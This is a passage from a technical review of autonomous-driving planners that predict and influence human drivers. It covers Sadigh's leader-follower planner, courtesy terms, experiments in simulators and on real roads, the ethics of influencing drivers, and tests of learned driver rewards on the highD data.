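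Fisac and colleagues tried this remedy in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre. They started the optimiser from trajectories with full left steering, full right steering and no steering for each car, and extended the horizon from 0.5 to 2 seconds. The robot still never overtook, whichever start they used, with or without the influence term. They attribute the failure to the assumption that the driver knows the robot's plan several seconds ahead. This suggests that better optimisation alone would not have solved the problem, although three kinds of starting trajectory are too few to rule out a better plan that the optimiser missed.

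The planner is also limited because it uses only the driver's most likely trajectory, even though maximum entropy IRL gives a probability for every trajectory. Suppose the driver can either brake or speed up, and braking scores 1 higher. The model predicts that the driver will brake about 73% of the time, but the planner treats braking as certain.

In the running example this does no harm, because the robot's reward falls linearly with v, so only the average speed matters. But suppose the robot also needed the driver's speed to be below 0.9 to merge safely. The planner would predict 0.875 and go ahead. With the standard deviation of 0.1 from the fitted recordings, the driver's speed would be above 0.9 about 40% of the time.

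Sadigh names planning with a distribution as an important next step. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* does this in part. Its robot assigns a probability to each of several driver types, such as attentive and distracted, and averages the gradient over them. The robot must solve the driver's problem separately for every type, and each type still has just one response. Averaging over the full distribution would also remove the jumps, since the probability of braking would rise gradually as the robot moved over. But it would bring back the integral that the local approximation was meant to avoid.

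### Running time and the horizon

Sadigh describes the planner as close to real time. Each time it improves the robot's plan, it must solve the driver's problem again and compute a set of second derivatives, and both become larger with a longer horizon. In Fisac and colleagues' tests, the version with a 2-second horizon and several starting plans could not run in real time, and longer horizons were intractable even for offline analysis.

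Fisac and colleagues say a lane change typically takes 1.5 seconds, three times their trajectory planner's horizon. The robot may therefore commit to a merge before it can predict that the merge will end badly. Sadigh says that a planner for real roads would need a longer horizon. Fisac and colleagues instead add a long-term value, computed from a simplified game, to the end of each short plan.

They also saved computing time by treating the influence term, ∂u_H*/∂u_R, as about zero. Their optimiser improves the robot's plan against the driver's predicted actions, updates the prediction, and repeats. They found that using the full gradient took substantially more computation and, in some situations, made the cars drive more aggressively. In a difficult simulated merge, cars that used it tried to move in before they had passed the driver, and collided. In other situations it made no difference.

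Dropping the influence term makes planning faster, but it also changes what the robot does. In the running example, the robot without the term chooses a = 0 however many times it updates its prediction, so it loses the behaviour that the original planner was built to produce. The collisions are a reason for caution about the influence term, but they happened with the long-term value added and with a simulated driver, so they don't show how often the original planner would collide with real people.

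### What newer solvers have improved

The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls the nested problem computationally challenging to solve in real time, but some robots now do it, mainly by turning the two problems into one.

The planner replaces the driver's optimisation with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These extend the rule that the slope is zero at a peak, so that it also covers problems with hard limits. The slope at the solution may then be nonzero, provided that going further uphill would break a limit the solution has already reached. The solver searches for the robot's plan and the driver's response together, with the KKT conditions as constraints, so it doesn't have to solve the driver's optimisation before each improvement of the plan. In the running example, it would choose a and v together to maximise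 −a² − v, subject to −50(v − 1) − 50(v − 1 + a) = 0. The answer is again a = 0.25 and v = 0.875.

Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, used this method on a small wheeled robot among pedestrians at the Technical University of Munich. The robot planned 2 seconds ahead in steps of 0.25 seconds and replanned ten times a second. Solving the planning problem took 0.10 to 0.11 seconds on average, depending on the area, which is about as long as the interval between plans but well within the 0.25-second step that Samavi and colleagues use as their standard. To solve it this quickly, the planner modelled only the two people closest to colliding with the robot and treated everyone else as a static obstacle.

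The robot drove itself for 6.73 kilometres in just under two hours, and its operators took over 49 times. More than half of the takeovers were on or near pavements, where the robot could not detect steps going down. These preliminary results show that a moving robot can solve the nested problem, but without a comparison planner they do not show that doing so improves navigation. *SM2ITH* (2025) extends the same approach to robots that also have an arm.

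The human model in both systems is much simpler than a learned driver reward. Each pedestrian follows a fixed rule called ORCA, which picks the collision-free velocity closest to the one they intend. This inner problem is convex, so it has no separate local optima and any solution of the KKT conditions is a true best response. This isn't guaranteed for a driver's reward with bell-shaped features, where the KKT conditions may also hold at a response that is poor for the driver. Because the solver chooses the response along with the robot's plan, it can settle on that poor response if doing so improves the robot's objective.

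The same method has been applied to cars, again with simpler models of the other driver. *Video2Track* (2026) uses it to steer a car that creates difficult situations for an automated vehicle on a test track, and recomputes the plan in each planning cycle. It models the automated vehicle as minimising control effort and departures from a reference path. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints* (2025) reports solving a constrained leader–follower problem in real time for overtaking. It tunes its model of the human driver to the most common overtaking decisions, and criticises earlier game-theoretic planners for assuming that the follower's response is known exactly.

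Single-level problems are still mathematically awkward. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) explains that the regularity conditions that standard optimality theory relies on fail at every feasible point of the natural single-level versions. A solver may work well in practice, but the usual guarantees about its solution do not apply.

Another improvement is to smooth hard limits. Howell and colleagues replace each limit with a penalty that rises steeply as the solution approaches it, and differentiate the smoothed problem. They found that smoothing helped the outer optimiser converge. In the running example with a minimum speed of 0.9, smoothing would make the derivative of the driver's response change gradually from −0.5 to 0 around a = 0.2 instead of all at once. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) proves for its own class of games that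 any positive amount of smoothing makes the follower's response continuously differentiable. Its method also starts each search for the follower's response from the previous solution, which saves time when the leader's plan has changed only slightly.

Limits still slow planning down. Howell and colleagues' work has the same nested structure, but its inner problem computes a machine's physics instead of a person's choice. Planning a swing-up for a two-link robot arm took 0.5 seconds without limits on its joint and 6.5 seconds with them.

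Some methods avoid the derivatives that are slow to compute. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) uses only first derivatives and does not need exact best responses. It also allows several followers, whereas Sadigh's planner is restricted to one human driver, which Sadigh considers an even bigger limitation than the short horizon or the single predicted response. A faster solver would not entirely remove this limitation, because it is unclear how to model several drivers who are also reacting to one another. Rabbani and colleagues use recorded or simulated interactions to learn in advance how one agent responds to the other's plan, so the robot has no inner optimisation to solve while it is moving. They deliberately leave out the influence term, so their planner looks for a Nash equilibrium and does not choose actions for their effect on the other agent.

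The leader–follower controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) needs no derivatives because it compares a finite set of candidate actions for each car. It cannot get stuck at a local optimum within that set, but its plan can only be as good as the candidates. When several responses are equally good for the follower, the controller plans for the one that is best for the leader. This is optimistic, since a driver who is indifferent between braking and holding speed has no reason to choose the one that helps the robot.

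Nash planners have become fast too. The one in *Game Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving*, from Stanford's MSL robotics laboratory, replans more than 70 times a second while respecting hard constraints. Computing speed is therefore a weaker reason to treat the driver as a follower.

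## Why does the planner influence drivers, and did it work on real people?

The planner influences drivers for one of two reasons. Engineers may add a term to the robot's reward for a particular human action, such as slowing down (designed influence). Or they may reward the robot only for its own driving, and it influences the driver because the driver's response affects how well it can drive (emergent influence).

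The running example has designed influence. The robot's reward was −a² − v, so the robot gains whenever the driver slows down, even if it has no use for the extra space. To get emergent influence, suppose instead that the robot needs to change lanes and that its reward is

R_R = 1.5a − a² − a·v

The first term rewards the robot for getting into the lane, and the second penalises it for steering hard. The third represents the risk of a collision, which grows with how far the robot is into the driver's path and how fast the driver is going. If the robot stays out of the path, the driver's speed doesn't affect its reward.

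A planner that holds the driver's speed fixed at 1 chooses a = 0.25. A planner that uses the driver's response, v = 1 − 0.5a, chooses a = 0.5, because moving over further also slows the driver, which makes the merge less risky. The driver slows to 0.75 of their preferred speed instead of 0.875, although nobody gave the robot the goal of slowing the driver.

Engineers can find designed influence by reading the reward function, and remove it by deleting a term. Emergent influence is harder to find because it depends on the robot's reward and the driver model together. To remove it, engineers would have to either penalise the robot for what it does to the driver or drop the influence term from the planner's gradient, which would also give up the bolder merge.

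### Three manoeuvres and the rewards behind them

Sadigh and colleagues tested deliberately influencing drivers in three scenarios. In the control condition, the robot's reward resembled the learned driver reward, so the robot avoided collisions and kept its speed up. In the experimental condition, they added a term to this reward, R_affect, for something they wanted the human driver to do.

In the slowing scenario, the two cars start in separate lanes of a highway, and R_affect is minus the square of the driver's speed. The robot moves in front of the driver because the planner predicts that the driver will then brake. With the control reward, the driver keeps driving undisturbed.

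In the lane scenario, the cars start in the same lane with the robot ahead. R_affect depends on the driver's sideways position. One version rewards the robot when the driver goes left, and the other when the driver goes right. The robot straddles two lanes, so the driver moves into the third.

In the junction scenario, the robot's reward is higher if the driver crosses first, so it backs up slightly. Dragan explains that this makes it safer for the driver to go and effectively signals to the driver. The modelled driver responds only to the extra distance, but a real driver may well take the reversing car to mean "after you". The planner can therefore correctly predict that the driver will cross, even though its model leaves out this reason for crossing.

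Merging in front of a driver can also be emergent. Sadigh and colleagues report that the robot does it to reach its own goal faster, as well as to slow the driver down, so the merge alone does not show which reward produced it. By contrast, a robot rewarded only for making progress would rarely have a reason to block two lanes or reverse at a junction.

### The simulator study

Sadigh recruited ten people, eight men and two women, who had all held a driving licence for at least two years. They drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Sadigh hypothesised that R_affect would be higher when the robot optimised for it, with real people as well as simulated drivers.

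| Scenario | What Sadigh measured | Result with R_affect | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Square of the driver's speed | Lower than in the control condition | F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Lane | Driver's sideways position | Further left or right, as planned | F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Junction | Whether the driver crossed first | More drivers crossed first | χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

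An F statistic compares the differences between conditions with the variation left over within them. It would be around 1 if the robot's reward made no difference. In the lane scenario, Sadigh also separately compared each version with the control condition. The shifts to the left (p < 0.0001) and to the right (p < 0.001) were both significant.

In the slowing scenario, drivers kept speeding up in the control condition but braked when the robot merged in front of them. At the junction, they crossed second on average in the control condition and first when the robot backed up.

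Sadigh also plotted a simulated driver who behaved exactly as the planner's model predicts. In the slowing scenario, the real drivers moved significantly in the planned direction but did not match the simulated driver. A robot can tolerate this difference if it only needs the driver to slow somewhat, but the difference could cause a collision if a safe merge depends on the driver reaching a particular speed, as in the earlier example with a limit of 0.9.

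The p-values make the evidence look broader than it is, because each of the ten people contributed many measurements. The statistics are convincing evidence that these ten people reacted to the robot, but much weaker evidence about drivers in general. If one driver in four would never make room, a random sample of ten would contain no such driver about 6% of the time. The statistics also measure how clearly the conditions differed, not how much the drivers slowed down.

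The study mainly tests whether adding R_affect changes what drivers do. Dragan describes the study's baseline as a robot that treats the person as an obstacle, but in Sadigh's dissertation the control and experimental conditions differ in the robot's reward. Neither condition used a robot that followed a fixed script to cut in. Such a robot might have slowed the drivers just as much, so the study does not show that the planner needed a learned reward to influence people.

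There is less evidence on emergent influence. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that a robot that accounts for how the driver will respond is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle. This result bears more directly on whether the method helps a robot car get where it is going. In both comparisons, though, success means that the robot did better, and the driver could have done worse.

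### What the manoeuvre costs the driver

The planner uses the driver's reward only to predict how the driver will respond, and the robot's own reward need not include it. A planner with an accurate model of what drivers dislike can therefore use that model to predict how much they will tolerate.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* that selfish rewards did little harm while robot cars kept out of everybody's way. As planners got better at using drivers' responses, the cars began to cut people off and inch forward at intersections to go first. Sun and colleagues (who include Dragan, a co-author of the original planner) think this behaviour is sometimes good, but not always.

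The running example shows what the driver loses. Set both of the driver's weights to 1, which leaves s at 0.5, so the robot still moves over by 0.25 and the driver still slows to 0.875. The driver's reward is then

−(0.875 − 1)² − (0.875 − 0.75)² = −0.031

compared with 0 if the robot had stayed out of the way. The robot gains 0.0625.

The driver's reward at the best response is −0.5a². If twice this is added to the robot's reward, the robot maximises −a² − (1 − 0.5a) − a², which gives a = 0.125. The robot intrudes only half as far and keeps three quarters of its gain, while the driver's loss falls by three quarters, to 0.008. The robot gives up little because the last part of its intrusion added little to its own reward but reduced the driver's reward the most.

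These numbers depend on the assumption that a unit of the driver's reward is worth as much as a unit of the robot's, which IRL does not establish. With the fitted weights of 25, the same rule would make the robot move over by only about 0.01, and by about 0.03 for the more erratic driver, whose weights were 6.25. Both drivers have the same s, but the robot would be more considerate to the steadier one, for no good reason. Engineers therefore have to decide how much a driver's inconvenience counts, because the size of the learned weights does not determine it.

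### The courtesy term

Sun and colleagues work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. They add a courtesy term to the robot's own cost:

C_R = C_self + λ · max(0, C_H − C_alt)

C_H is the driver's cost under the robot's plan, C_alt is what the driver's cost would have been in some better situation, and λ sets the weight on courtesy. The robot is penalized for making the driver worse off than in the comparison situation but not rewarded for making them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

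They try three comparison situations:

- The robot car is not there, and the driver does whatever is best for them on the empty stretch of road.
- The robot car is there only to help, and chooses its actions to make the driver's cost as low as possible.
- The robot car carries on as before, for example by holding its current speed.

When a robot merges in front of a driver who wants to keep a steady speed, all three comparisons give the same C_alt. They differ when a driver wants to turn right and the robot is coming straight on from the left. Compared with a robot that is absent or helpful, the driver could have turned at once, so a courteous robot slows down and lets them go. Compared with a robot that holds its speed, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so waiting leaves them no worse off and the courteous robot goes first.

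Under the third comparison, whatever the robot is already doing counts as acceptable. In the running example, a robot that had already moved over by 0.25 would incur no courtesy penalty for staying there. But under the other two comparisons, the driver has a claim to the road that the robot's passenger lacks. Sun and colleagues call the first comparison very generous and say it is fair to take the passenger's needs into account.

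They decided against adding the driver's cost to the robot's because that would penalize the robot for costs it had not caused, which might make it too cautious. This argument does not work for the helpful-robot comparison. There, C_alt is the driver's lowest achievable cost, a constant that the robot can't change. No plan can bring the driver's cost below it, so the maximum in the formula has no effect. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which plan is best, so the courtesy term produces the same plan as adding λ times the driver's cost.

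Sun and colleagues simulated these robots at one-tenth scale. When both cars started at 0.85 metres per second, increasing λ made the robot leave a larger gap as it merged ahead of the driver, until the driver no longer had to brake. At 0.9 metres per second, the selfish robot still cut in, but the courteous one slowed down and merged behind the driver. In a left turn across the driver's path, the selfish robot turned immediately and made the driver brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection.

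These simulations show that the term works as intended, but they probably understate how much influence the term would have to restrain. Sun and colleagues approximate the robot's plan by solving for each car in turn while holding the other car's actions fixed. This leaves out the influence term, so their selfish robot is not the full planner that Sadigh tested on people.

Courtesy to one driver can also be rude to another. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the robot's lane, and the robot has to use the oncoming lane to pass it while another car waits behind. The robot has a courtesy term for the oncoming driver but none for the car behind. With a large enough λ, it backs up to stop the car behind from pulling out, and lets the oncoming driver through before it passes the obstacle. Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on real roads, and that it is difficult to be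 courteous to everyone when there are many people.

### Are human drivers courteous?

Sun and colleagues also looked for courtesy in recorded driving. They took 153 left lane changes from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in California and used 100 of them to fit two rewards, one with a courtesy feature and one without. On the other 53, the trajectories planned with the courtesy feature were closer to what the drivers had done than those planned without it, and they left more space for the driver behind.

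An extra feature always helps a model fit its training data, so the result on the 53 new lane changes matters more. It shows that drivers behave as if they take the car behind into account, but not why. A driver who is afraid of being hit from behind would also leave more space, even without caring about the other driver's convenience.

The result still helps with prediction, since the five-feature reward in Sadigh's planner has no courtesy term. How courteous a robot should be is a separate question. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might set λ higher than it is for human drivers, particularly when the robot car has no passengers, but acknowledge that the right value is hard to choose.

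### Consideration tested on people

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tested how considerate a robot should be with real people. A human-driven car and a robot car start side by side and have to swap lanes before the road ends, 100 or 200 metres ahead. The robot plans for both cars by maximising

α · R_R + (1 − α) · R_H

where α is its selfishness. At α = 1 it counts only its own reward, and at α = 0 only the driver's. Bansal and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the 19 with a valid driving licence, who drove with a keyboard while looking down on the road from above. Nobody told them that a computer was driving the other car. Over 325 trials, these were the shares in which each car failed to reach its lane:

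| Selfishness α | Human failed | Robot failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Both cars did best at α = 0.6. People merged significantly faster with this considerate robot than with the fully selfish one. In this task, the robot itself did at least as well as when it was fully selfish.

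Better prediction may be part of the explanation. The planner assumes that both cars are pursuing the weighted reward, so the fully selfish robot predicts that the human will help it and ignore their own goal. Bansal and colleagues think this error is why the selfish robot had to keep changing its plans. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of giving weight to the driver's goal from the benefit of predicting the driver correctly. A selfish robot with an accurate driver model might have done better.

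People rated the completely unselfish robot the least considerate of all, although it was optimising only their reward. Its objective didn't include which lane it ended up in, so it drifted between lanes apparently at random, and nobody could tell what it was trying to do. Among the other robots, people found the less selfish ones more considerate.

Bansal and colleagues argue that Sadigh's planner would act like the fully selfish robot in this task, because the robot's reward depends on the driver only through collisions. They think Sadigh's method works well when designers write the desired human action into the robot's reward, but may be selfish when they reward only the robot's own goals. By their account, emergent influence needs a courtesy term more than designed influence does, but designed influence can be just as selfish. The robot that blocks two lanes is explicitly rewarded for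 moving the driver, whether or not the move is good for the driver.

### Rearranging traffic to fit more cars on the road

Influence might also benefit people outside the encounter. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) proposes using it to fit more cars on a road. Robot cars can follow one another closely (platooning), but they have to keep a normal distance behind a human-driven car. When the two kinds of car are mixed, few robot cars have another robot car directly ahead of them. The robot cars would therefore influence human drivers to move out from between them.

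The gain is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of robot cars in a lane, L the length of a car, h the normal gap and k the short gap between two robot cars. In random order, a car and the one ahead of it are both robots with probability p², so the average space per car is

L + p²k + (1 − p²)h

If all the robot cars are together in one platoon, almost every robot car gets the short gap, and the average falls to

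L + pk + (1 − p)h

For example, suppose that cars are 5 metres long, the normal gap is 30 metres, the short gap is 5 metres, and half the cars are robots. A car then takes up 28.75 metres on average in random order and 22.5 metres in a platoon, so platooning raises the number of cars in a kilometre of lane from about 35 to about 44.

Lazar and colleagues prove that an ideal arrangement can at most double the capacity of a road on which every lane has the same mixture of cars in random order. They also prove that if the cars are already sorted between lanes as well as possible, reordering them within lanes can multiply the capacity of a road with n lanes by at most 2n/(2n − 1), which is 1.2 for three lanes. Both limits assume that cars have no length and that platooning cars leave no gap. With the distances in the example, their more exact formulas give a capacity gain of at most 30% for the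 ideal arrangement over the random one, and at most 8% for reordering within lanes on a three-lane road where the cars are already sorted between lanes.

On wide roads, most of the gain comes from putting robot cars and human drivers in different lanes. A sign reserving a lane for robot cars could do much of that openly, which weakens the case for influencing individual drivers there. On a single-lane road, cars can't be sorted into lanes, so the whole gain comes from changing their order, but overtaking is also hardest there.

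Lazar and colleagues reorder the cars by pairing each robot car with one human driver and using Sadigh's planner, with the desired human action included in the robot's reward. For example, a robot might slow down in front of a driver so that the driver gets impatient and changes lanes. They demonstrate the reordering in simulation, and write that optimising the robot's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the driver's actions. Their capacity formula counts cars travelling steadily at normal speed. It does not subtract the delay from the braking and lane changing needed to reorder the cars, which could be large if new cars keep joining the road.

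Robot cars can also reduce congestion without putting pressure on nearby drivers. Sadigh describes simulations in which some robot cars take longer routes to relieve the busiest roads. Average delay in the best equilibrium with these altruistic cars was a quarter of that in the worst equilibrium with selfish ones, though the gain over typical traffic would presumably be smaller. The robot cars' passengers have longer trips, but a company could compensate them with cheaper rides. A driver who changes lanes because a robot has deliberately slowed down gets no such compensation, though they may benefit from smoother traffic.

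### Is it acceptable to influence other drivers?

One reason to let a robot car influence drivers is that human drivers influence each other all the time. Somebody who edges into a dense lane relies on the next driver to make room, and most people accept this as part of driving. A robot that refuses to do the same spares other drivers from braking when it cuts in, but it may get stuck and delay everyone behind it. Sadigh argues that influencing actions make robot cars more assertive and efficient, and in many settings safer.

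Influencing a driver can also help that driver. At the junction, the robot makes its intention clearer by reversing, and the driver gets to go first. If the robot sat still, both might be left waiting. A planner with a suitable courtesy term can look for manoeuvres like this one and avoid those that help only the robot.

The first objection to influencing other drivers is that they haven't agreed to it. They usually don't know what the robot's reward is, and they have no practical way to refuse, since not braking may cause a crash. Human drivers don't ask for consent before merging either, but their purpose is usually obvious, and the other driver can judge whether it is reasonable. It is much harder to judge a car that sits across two lanes because its reward depends on where somebody else drives. The objection is therefore stronger against designed influence, especially when the driver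 can't see its purpose and might not share it.

The other objection is that the robot saves its passenger time by making another driver brake. A company that sells robot cars has a commercial reason to count its passenger's time more heavily than a stranger's. The same reward function could run in every car of a fleet, so it could affect far more people than one rude human driver does. The robot also makes the other driver partly responsible for safety. If it enters a gap that will be large enough only if the driver brakes, the driver has to notice and react in time. A robot could first make a small movement to find out whether the driver is paying attention, but that also imposes on the driver.

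A courtesy term removes some of the burden that the robot shifts onto drivers, because it makes the robot give up manoeuvres that gain it little and inconvenience the driver a lot. It does not address consent, and it protects drivers only as far as the learned reward describes what they mind. If the reward has no feature for being startled or insulted, the robot incurs no penalty for startling or insulting people. Sadigh's study also did not establish how much drivers would tolerate in ordinary traffic, where they meet such cars every day and may stop giving way.

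## How well does a learned reward predict real driving?

In Sadigh's simulator study, people braked when the robot cut in, as the driver model predicted, but almost any driver model would have predicted that. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested whether a learned reward can predict what drivers do in ordinary traffic, which is harder. They wrote that planners using such rewards had until then been demonstrated only in simplified simulations. The other driver was either a program or a person who saw the road from above, as in a video game, and felt no motion and faced no risk.

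### A test on German motorways

Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the driver model from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, whose code is public. Their version uses four of Sadigh's five features and leaves out heading. They set each driver's preferred speed to the highest speed that driver reached in the recording.

One test has three steps. Researchers first choose recordings of natural driving, preferably made without the drivers' knowledge. They then check whether the model driver makes the same manoeuvre as the person, such as changing lanes. If it makes a manoeuvre that people do make, they check whether its timing and safety margins are also like a person's. A single average error in position could hide a crash, because a car that drifts into another car may be only a metre or two from where the person drove.

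They used all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from 57 of the 60 recordings in the highD drone data. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward has no feature for that rule.

They fitted separate weights to each lane change with Levine and Koltun's approximation. The fit failed for 2,302 lane changes (41%). In 97% of these failures, the optimiser moved strongly towards a positive weight on the speed feature, which would mean that the driver enjoyed being away from their preferred speed. With such a weight, the reward may no longer curve downwards, in which case the approximation fails.

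The other 3,279 fits each produced a model driver. Siebinga and colleagues put each one in the scene it had learned from and gave it the exact future path of every neighbouring car, which made the test as easy as possible.

| What the model driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 593 | 18.1% |
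| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, while none of the human drivers did. With the failed fits included, it reproduced fewer than one in four of the original lane changes.

Even the model drivers' successful lane changes were too tight. As they crossed into the next lane, people were on average 1.05 seconds behind the car ahead, and the model drivers 0.85 seconds. Siebinga and colleagues also measured the time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. Its inverse averaged 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the model, equivalent to about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. When people follow another car, they drift back and forth around a preferred gap, but most of the model drivers that stayed in their lane closed in and tailgated.

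These percentages don't measure how often Sadigh's planner would fail. The model drivers drove for a whole recording, so small errors could build up, whereas a receding-horizon planner starts a new prediction from the observed positions at every step. The test also covered drivers changing lanes, not drivers responding to a car that cuts in. Siebinga and colleagues did not connect the model to a planner and say they cannot tell which errors a planner could tolerate. But some would clearly matter. For example, a robot might speed up alongside a driver it predicts will stay in their lane, just as that driver moves over.

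### What went wrong

Missing or badly designed features are the cause with the most direct evidence. The bump-shaped collision feature has a fixed size, and people often change lanes into a space that it covers. The fitted reward can match this behavior only if the feature has a low weight. Moving into the left lane still reduces the model driver's reward a little, so it stays in its lane, catches up with the vehicle ahead and drives into it, because the low weight makes the penalty for a collision small. Siebinga and colleagues found this pattern by examining randomly selected trajectories, and they recommend replacing distance with time to collision. They did not refit the model with the new feature, so the number of crashes it would prevent is unknown.

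In this study, the cause cannot be the use of one reward for all drivers, because each lane change had its own weights. If anything, the fits had too little data, because each used only one lane change.

Another plausible cause is the model driver's short planning horizon of five video frames, which is 0.2 seconds, or about six metres at the average speed. A person may join a slow left lane to overtake a truck farther ahead, but doing so brings no benefit within 0.2 seconds. The short horizon might also explain why some model drivers left the road. Siebinga and colleagues limited sideways acceleration to 1.63 m/s², so a car drifting sideways at 1 m/s needs about 0.6 seconds to stop the drift, three times the planning horizon.

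Simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) support this explanation. They used a merging task from the same line of research as Sadigh's planner. When the reward for speed was high, simulated drivers who planned three or five steps ahead overtook by going off the road. Drivers with the same rewards who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other two cars. Siebinga and colleagues kept the planning horizon fixed, so their results cannot separate its effect from that of the features.

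Local optima in the solver are less likely to explain the missing lane changes, even though the reward has a separate peak in each lane and a solver could get stuck at the wrong one. A car that starts out driving straight can move only about three centimetres sideways in 0.2 seconds, so even a perfect solver could not find a plan that reaches the other lane within the horizon. Bad solutions might still explain some of the collisions, but the study does not test for them.

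It also cannot test the assumption that people are nearly optimal. The fit allows for drivers who are only locally optimal, but the model driver always takes the action it scores highest. If a person and the model driver behave differently, we can't tell from the recordings whether the person made a mistake or cares about something the features leave out.

Chan and colleagues could separate these explanations because they simulated people with known rewards and known biases. When they treated a biased person as a rational one who makes random errors, the estimated reward was sometimes worse than if they had ignored the person's behaviour. They confirmed in the driving task that this wrong assumption does harm. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to improve the estimate.

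A driver's bias can even help the robot learn the driver's reward, if the robot models the bias correctly. In the merging task, the driver had one of four possible rewards. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed half of the uncertainty about which reward it was, while watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none, because that driver merged in much the same way under all four.

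### How large an error can a plan survive?

Chapter 6 of Sadigh's dissertation takes it for granted that the learned reward is wrong and tests how much error a plan can withstand. Let R_H be the learned reward and R† the driver's true one, and suppose that they never differ by more than δ:

|R_H(x0, u_R, u_H) − R†(x0, u_R, u_H)| < δ

The test holds the robot's plan fixed. It then searches for the human actions that are worst for the robot, among all those that would be optimal under some true reward within the bound. Searching through every possible reward would be hopeless, but Sadigh proves that the search only has to consider actions for which

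R_H(x0, u_R, u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

where R_H* is the learned reward of the predicted response. The true reward could be δ lower than the learned one for the predicted response and δ higher for some other response. The driver might therefore prefer any response that scores less than 2δ below the predicted one.

In the running example, suppose again that the robot moves over by 0.25 and can merge safely only if the driver's speed falls below 0.9. The predicted speed is 0.875. With both weights at 25, driving at 0.9 instead lowers the driver's reward by only 50 × 0.025² = 0.031, so the plan becomes unsafe once δ exceeds about 0.016. For the more erratic driver, whose weights were 6.25, the threshold is about 0.004. The size of δ must therefore be judged relative to the scale of the reward.

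Nobody can observe the true reward, so Sadigh estimated δ by having people compare two trajectories, A and B, and pick the better one. Suppose the learned reward scores B higher by 0.3 but the person picks A. The learned reward must then have overrated B relative to A by more than 0.3. If the person picks B, the learned reward overrated B relative to A by less than 0.3 or not at all. Each answer therefore places the difference between the learned reward's errors on the two trajectories above or below a known number. A fast algorithm then finds the distribution of these differences that makes the answers most likely.

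Sadigh used 100 comparisons to set δ at 0.1, then tested plans for two simulated cases, a lane change and an intersection. Both plans were safe if the driver followed the learned reward exactly. In the lane change, the search found no violation until δ reached 0.11, so that plan passed. The intersection plan failed because the search found a violation at 0.025, and at 0.05 the cars collided.

The lane change passed only narrowly, and δ is uncertain. Sadigh calls 0.74 the confidence level for this bound, but earlier in the chapter the same symbol stands for the tolerated error. Depending on the reading, up to 26% or up to 74% of the differences could fall outside the bound. A pass shows only that the search found no failure, and Sadigh suspects that the search got stuck in local optima at the intersection. On the other hand, a real robot could replan when the driver did something unexpected,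 which the test does not allow. Sadigh also acknowledges that the trajectories people prefer in a comparison may differ from how they drive.

### When the plan needs the driver to brake

The same prediction error does more harm if the robot is relying on influencing the driver. Suppose a robot travelling at 25 m/s moves in 10 metres ahead of a driver going 28 m/s, then holds its speed. If the driver brakes at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks to 5.5 metres by the time their speeds match. If the driver brakes half as hard, it shrinks to 1 metre. If the driver doesn't brake, the cars collide after 3.3 seconds, unless the robot notices in time and has room to get out of the way.

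A planner that assumed the driver would hold their speed would not have chosen this merge. It would have waited for a gap that was safe even if the driver didn't brake. If the driver then braked, the prediction would be wrong, but the robot would have extra room. The plan would be unsafe only if the driver sped up.

In the earlier merging example, where the reward is 1.5a − a² − a·v, a planner that assumes the driver will respond moves the robot over by 0.5, and one that assumes the driver will hold a constant speed moves it over by 0.25. If the driver slows as predicted, the reward is 0.125 for the bolder merge and 0.094 for the cautious one. If the driver ignores the robot, the rewards are 0 and 0.063. Compared with the cautious merge, the bolder one gains 0.031 if the driver responds and loses 0.063 otherwise, so it has the higher average reward only if more than two drivers in three respond.

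### Learned rewards against a physics-based model

Song's 2026 study also uses highD, and its results are more favorable to learned rewards. The task is to predict whether a driver next to a tight gap will cut in within three seconds. Song compared four learned models with an earlier game-theoretic model by Wang and colleagues. That model computes each driver's payoff from a car-following formula and the braking needed to avoid a crash. Precision is the share of predicted cut-ins that happened, and recall is the share of real cut-ins the model predicted.

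| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based game | 59.8% | 4.4% | 39.0% |
| Learned, basic features | 75.1% | 46.7% | 33.4% |
| Learned, more detailed features | 76.4% | 51.0% | 24.0% |
| Learned, with recent history | 72.1% | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| Learned, with simulated outcomes | 66.4% | 5.3% | 26.0% |

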